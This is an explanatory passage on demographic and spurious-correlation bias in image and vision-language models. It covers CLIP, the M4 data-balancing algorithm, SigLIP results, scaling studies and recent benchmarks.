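A more realistic test used Dollar Street, a collection of household objects photographed in homes of very different incomes around the world. The fine-tuning set had 128 images of 15 kinds of object, 90% of them from COCO, whose pictures come mostly from richer countries. A network pretrained on GeoDE, a geographically diverse collection, had the right object among its top five guesses for 13.1% of the Dollar Street images, compared with 8.4% for a network pretrained on ImageNet. When the share of Dollar Street images in the fine-tuning set rose from 10% to 20%, the ImageNet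 network reached 21.7%. About 13 well-chosen photographs therefore did more than a different pretraining set. (All these figures are low. With only 15 possible answers, random guessing would put the right one in the top five a third of the time, so the networks were presumably choosing among more.)

Both remedies add images of whatever is rare in the fine-tuning set, even if that makes the set less like the data the model will be used on. The type of bias still determines which images to add. A network that has never seen bar soap needs pictures of it, but adding portraits of women would not weaken the link between eye bags and men unless some of the women had eye bags.

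### How CLIP classifies images

Many current image models are pretrained on images with captions instead of class labels. The best-known example is CLIP (contrastive language-image pretraining), which OpenAI introduced in 2021. It has two networks, one that turns an image into a list of numbers, $z$, and one that turns a caption into a list of the same length, $t$. Training on image-caption pairs from the web makes $z$ and $t$ similar when the image and caption belong together and dissimilar otherwise.

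To classify an image, the user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a landbird" and "a photo of a waterbird". The model gives caption $k$ the probability

$$p_k=\frac{e^{\,z\cdot t_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{\,z\cdot t_j/T}}$$

where $z\cdot t_k$ is the similarity and $T$ is a number learned in training. This is called zero-shot classification, because the model needs no labelled examples of the classes. Small differences in similarity can matter a great deal. If $T$ is 0.01, similarities of 0.26 and 0.25 give probabilities of 73% and 27%.

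Any phrase can serve as a class, including one that names an attribute. If a user supplies a picture of an empty car and the classes "man" and "woman", the model will return one of them.

### Representation bias and association bias

Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, divide the biases of such models into two kinds. Representation bias concerns how common each group is (a first-order statistic), and association bias concerns how groups and labels go together (a second-order statistic). In a dataset they are

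$$\max_k\big|\pi_k-P(s_k{=}1)\big| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_{k,r}\big|P(y_r{=}1\mid s_k{=}1)-P(y_r{=}1\mid s_k{=}0)\big|$$

where $s_k$ records whether an example shows group $k$, $\pi_k$ is the share that group ought to have, and $y_r$ records whether the example shows occupation $r$. If men appear in 80% of the images and the target is 50%, the representation bias is 0.3.

The same formulas apply to a model's predictions. Association bias is then a demographic parity gap, so it corresponds to Type II bias. Representation bias is harder to classify because in a dataset it means scarcity, but in a model it means a tendency to predict "man" when the image shows nobody. A model could have this tendency without being less accurate on women, or be less accurate on women without having it. It looks more like the tendency to predict the larger class that an imbalanced training set produces,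 with the attribute in place of the label.

### The M4 balancing algorithm

To remove both biases from the data, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues give each image-caption pair a weight $q$ between 0 and 1 and keep the pair with that probability. The weights have to satisfy two sets of constraints:

$$\big|E[q\,(s_k-\pi_k)]\big|\le\epsilon_R \qquad\text{and}\qquad \big|E[q\,(s_k-\pi_k)\,y_r]\big|\le\epsilon_D$$

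where $E$ is the average over the data and the $\epsilon$s are small tolerances. The first set fixes the groups' overall shares, and the second fixes their shares within each occupation. Suppose 1,000 pairs include 50 pilots, and the target is equal numbers of men and women:

| | Male pilots | Female pilots | Other men | Other women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40 | 10 | 560 | 390 |
| Weight | 0.25 | 1 | 0.70 | 1 |
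| After | 10 | 10 | 390 | 390 |

This keeps 80% of the data, the most that exact balance allows. With many overlapping groups and occupations nobody can work out the weights by hand, so the algorithm, called Multi-Modal Moment Matching or M4, finds them step by step:

1. **Label the pairs.** A classifier looks for sex and occupation in the image, and a text search looks for them in the caption. M4 keeps the two sets of labels separate and balances every combination, because merging them can hide a correlation that exists in only one.
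2. **Compute a weight.** Each constraint has a penalty, and $v$ is the list of penalties. For each pair, M4 computes $\eta-(v\cdot a+\mu)/u$ and cuts the result off at 0 and at the maximum weight. Here $\eta$ is the share of the data to keep, $a$ lists how far the pair pushes each constraint towards violation, $u$ is the pair's usefulness, and $\mu$ keeps the average weight at $\eta$.
3. **Update the penalties.** M4 adds $\tau(q/\eta)\,a$ to $v$ and $\tau(q/\eta-1)$ to $\mu$, where $\tau$ sets the step size. A surplus of male pilots thus raises the penalty on male pilots, which lowers their weight the next time one comes up.
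4. **Sample the data** with the final weights. In the experiments, M4 could keep 90% of the pairs.

One version of the balanced data also removed correlations between sex and 42 proxies suggested by a language model, such as "briefcase" and "tools". The concern was that a model might link pilots with men through cockpits, if cockpits look like machinery and machinery is correlated with men elsewhere in the data.

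### Fine-tuning CLIP on balanced data

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained more than 150 CLIP models, each on a billion image-text pairs. They trained some models on only the original data or only the balanced data. They switched others from one dataset to the other after 10% or 90% of training, so that the last stage worked like fine-tuning. To measure representation bias, they compared the probabilities that the models assigned to "man" and "woman" on about 8,000 ImageNet pictures. To measure association bias, they compared how strongly the models linked each occupation with pictures of men and with pictures of women.

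Representation bias depended heavily on the data used last, even if that was only the final 100 million pairs. Association bias changed gradually with the total time spent on balanced data, regardless of whether that time came first or last. A short final stage on balanced data therefore left most of the association bias in place. This is probably because one shift in how similar the word "man" is to all images can remove a general preference for it, whereas associations are spread over many combinations of words and images.

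The proxies also reduced representation bias but increased association bias. The researchers think the extra constraints competed with the original ones when M4 could not satisfy them all.

Balancing improved classification on average but worsened retrieval, the task of finding the right caption for an image or the right image for a caption. M4 mostly discards pictures of people, and detections of "adult" in the data fell by about a quarter. This does little harm on ImageNet, which has few labels for people, but about 40% of COCO's images have captions that mention them. The researchers got the same pattern when they instead dropped pictures of people at random, which is good evidence for this explanation.

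The loss in retrieval disappeared when Alabdulmohsin and colleagues used better data and a newer design, SigLIP, which is a CLIP-type model that classifies each image-caption pair separately as matching or not. They trained it on 10 billion examples, after discarding pairs whose caption did not fit the image. In the table, association bias is the largest difference for any occupation between how often the model picked a man's picture and how often it picked a woman's.

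| Measure | Original data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| Association bias, FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 |
| Association bias, UTKFace (faces) | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| Association bias, MIAP (everyday photographs) | 28.4 | 20.5 |
| ImageNet accuracy, zero-shot | 77.0% | 77.5% |
| COCO, right caption in the top five | 86.0% | 87.1% |

Even with balanced data from the start, 72% to 88% of the association bias remained. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues conclude that balancing alone is not enough.

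### Why the two studies differ on fine-tuning

Wang and Russakovsky recommend correcting a correlation in the fine-tuning data, while Alabdulmohsin and colleagues recommend balancing the data from the start because fine-tuning does little to correct associations. "Fine-tuning" means different things in the two studies, so their advice conflicts less than it seems to.

Wang and Russakovsky trained a network for one task, with a correct label on every image, and corrected the one correlation that mattered for that task. The final layer was new, so it had not already learned to associate eye bags with men. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues continued CLIP's general training on captions, then tested it on many occupations using word representations it had been learning since the start. Their balanced data also retained correlations that M4's labels missed.

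Where the experiments are comparable, the results are similar. Eye bags needed eight times as many images as earrings before the starting point stopped mattering, so correlations faded gradually in that study too. Wang and Russakovsky also cite a study by Salman and colleagues in which pretrained biases survived fine-tuning on unbiased data, and they attribute the difference to frozen layers. (Retraining only the last layer can also correct a shortcut, but they point out that the comparable experiments on CelebA had about 130,000 images available.)

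A team that will fine-tune a model for a single task can therefore concentrate on its own data. If people will use the model zero-shot, no later stage can correct it, so the pretraining data matter much more.

### SigLIP 2

Google DeepMind has since released SigLIP 2, a successor to SigLIP trained on 40 billion examples from data filtered with M4. In *SigLIP 2*, Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) reported representation bias and the largest accuracy gap between income levels on Dollar Street, but not association bias. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested SigLIP and SigLIP 2 for shortcuts on CelebA's blond-hair task and UrbanCars, a set of composite pictures in which the background and a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow, can each suggest the wrong type of car. The table combines the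 two papers' results at the same model and image size.

| Measure | SigLIP | SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Representation bias | 35.5 | 7.3 |
| Accuracy gap by income | 32.0 points | 31.1 points |
| Worst-group accuracy, CelebA | 85.9% | 85.5% |
| Worst-group accuracy, UrbanCars | 36.8% | 34.4% |

SigLIP chose "man" over "woman" for about 85.5% of random images and SigLIP 2 for about 57.3%. The models also differ in other ways, including the languages in their data, but a multilingual version of SigLIP without the filtering still scored 37.3, so the filtering probably caused most of the drop. The other measures hardly changed, as expected, because M4 removes only imbalances that someone has listed, and the list did not include income, hair colour or car backgrounds.

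Both models do well on CelebA, with worst-group accuracy close to that of Group DRO in the earlier comparisons, although neither was trained on the CelebA task. A zero-shot model isn't trained on a benchmark's own training set, so any correlations it has learned came from its web data.

### More data and larger models

More training data seems to help with underrepresentation but not with the other biases. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained on 1, 10 and 100 billion different web examples. Each model was trained on 100 billion examples in total, so the smaller datasets were repeated many times. Going from 10 to 100 billion different examples left the preference for "man" at around 85% and did not reduce the associations between sex and occupation. It did improve performance on what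 is rare online. For example, one model's accuracy at identifying the country where a Dollar Street photograph was taken rose from 35.9% to 41.7%.

A larger random sample has the same proportions and correlations as a smaller one, but it contains more distinct images of every rare group. Wang and colleagues also report smaller accuracy gaps between groups. The evidence is stronger for region, where the gap shrank for all three model sizes (from 4.0 to 2.8 points in one case), than for income, where it grew for one of the three. Filtering the data for quality with CLIP improved results on standard Western benchmarks but reduced cultural diversity, so filtering can itself make some groups underrepresented.

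Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, traced models' gender associations back to the data. They used automatic classifiers to label nearly 200 million people in LAION-400M, a public set of web images and captions. About 42% appeared to be men and 35% women, and the rest were unclear or mixed. They then took more than 2,000 words for social roles, such as "sailor", and compared how often each word accompanied pictures of women to how strongly CLIP linked it to women. A linear fit between the two explained 57% to 71% of the variation in CLIP's associations, depending on the test images. For the image generator Stable Diffusion, a linear fit explained about 64%.

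This is strong evidence that models pick up associations from simple co-occurrence. The 60% to 70% figure describes differences between words, so it does not capture a general preference for men that affects every word equally. Removing the co-occurrences would therefore not necessarily remove 60% to 70% of the bias. Results for race were inconclusive because too few words appeared often enough with people who were not White.

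Larger models are not reliably better at resisting shortcuts. Sarridis and colleagues tested 194 public models zero-shot. The table gives the rank correlation between each property and performance.

| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of training set | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

In comparisons where only model size differed, the larger model's worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was 4.2 points lower on average. But it was higher in 12 cases and lower in 13, so size seems to have no consistent effect. SigLIP 2 scored 82.4% in its base size, 34.4% in the next size tested and 50.4% in the largest.

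Swings of that size may partly reflect the captions. The model chooses between descriptions such as "sedan" and "pickup", and if one description matches all cars slightly too well, accuracy in the worst cell falls whether or not the model uses the background. But the results by cell do point to a shortcut. The correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 when both background and object matched the car, and only 0.16 when both conflicted with it. An overall preference for one type of car would not produce that difference.

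Sarridis and colleagues also credit careful selection of training data with gains of up to 25 points on UrbanCars. However, that figure compares datasets used by different kinds of model, and in the same results, models trained on the filtered DataComp-1B and the unfiltered CommonPool-1B both averaged 62.0%.

### Models that answer in words

The newest vision-language models combine an image network with a language model and answer questions in sentences. Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, gave four of them more than 800 pictures of workers whose sex was hidden, for instance by protective clothing. When forced to choose, the models tended to answer "male", even for occupations with a strong female stereotype. Their internal activity for the same pictures often leaned towards "female".

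A model that relied on the stereotype would have labeled those workers as women. The answers look more like representation bias, with a default that overrides the association. Removing correlations between sex and occupation would therefore not be enough. A test of the answers alone would also miss the model's underlying associations.

*Escaping the SpuriVerse*, a June 2025 benchmark, covers shortcuts more broadly, with 1,364 multiple-choice questions about 124 spurious correlations drawn from mistakes that GPT-4o had made on real images. The best of 15 models answered 37.1% correctly. Because the questions began as one model's errors, the low score is weak evidence of how often shortcuts cause mistakes in ordinary use, and newer models may do better. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples of many different shortcuts raised accuracy to 78.4%, and the improvement extended to correlations that were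 not in the training examples. Unlike most of the remedies described so far, this one may not require someone to identify the shortcut first.
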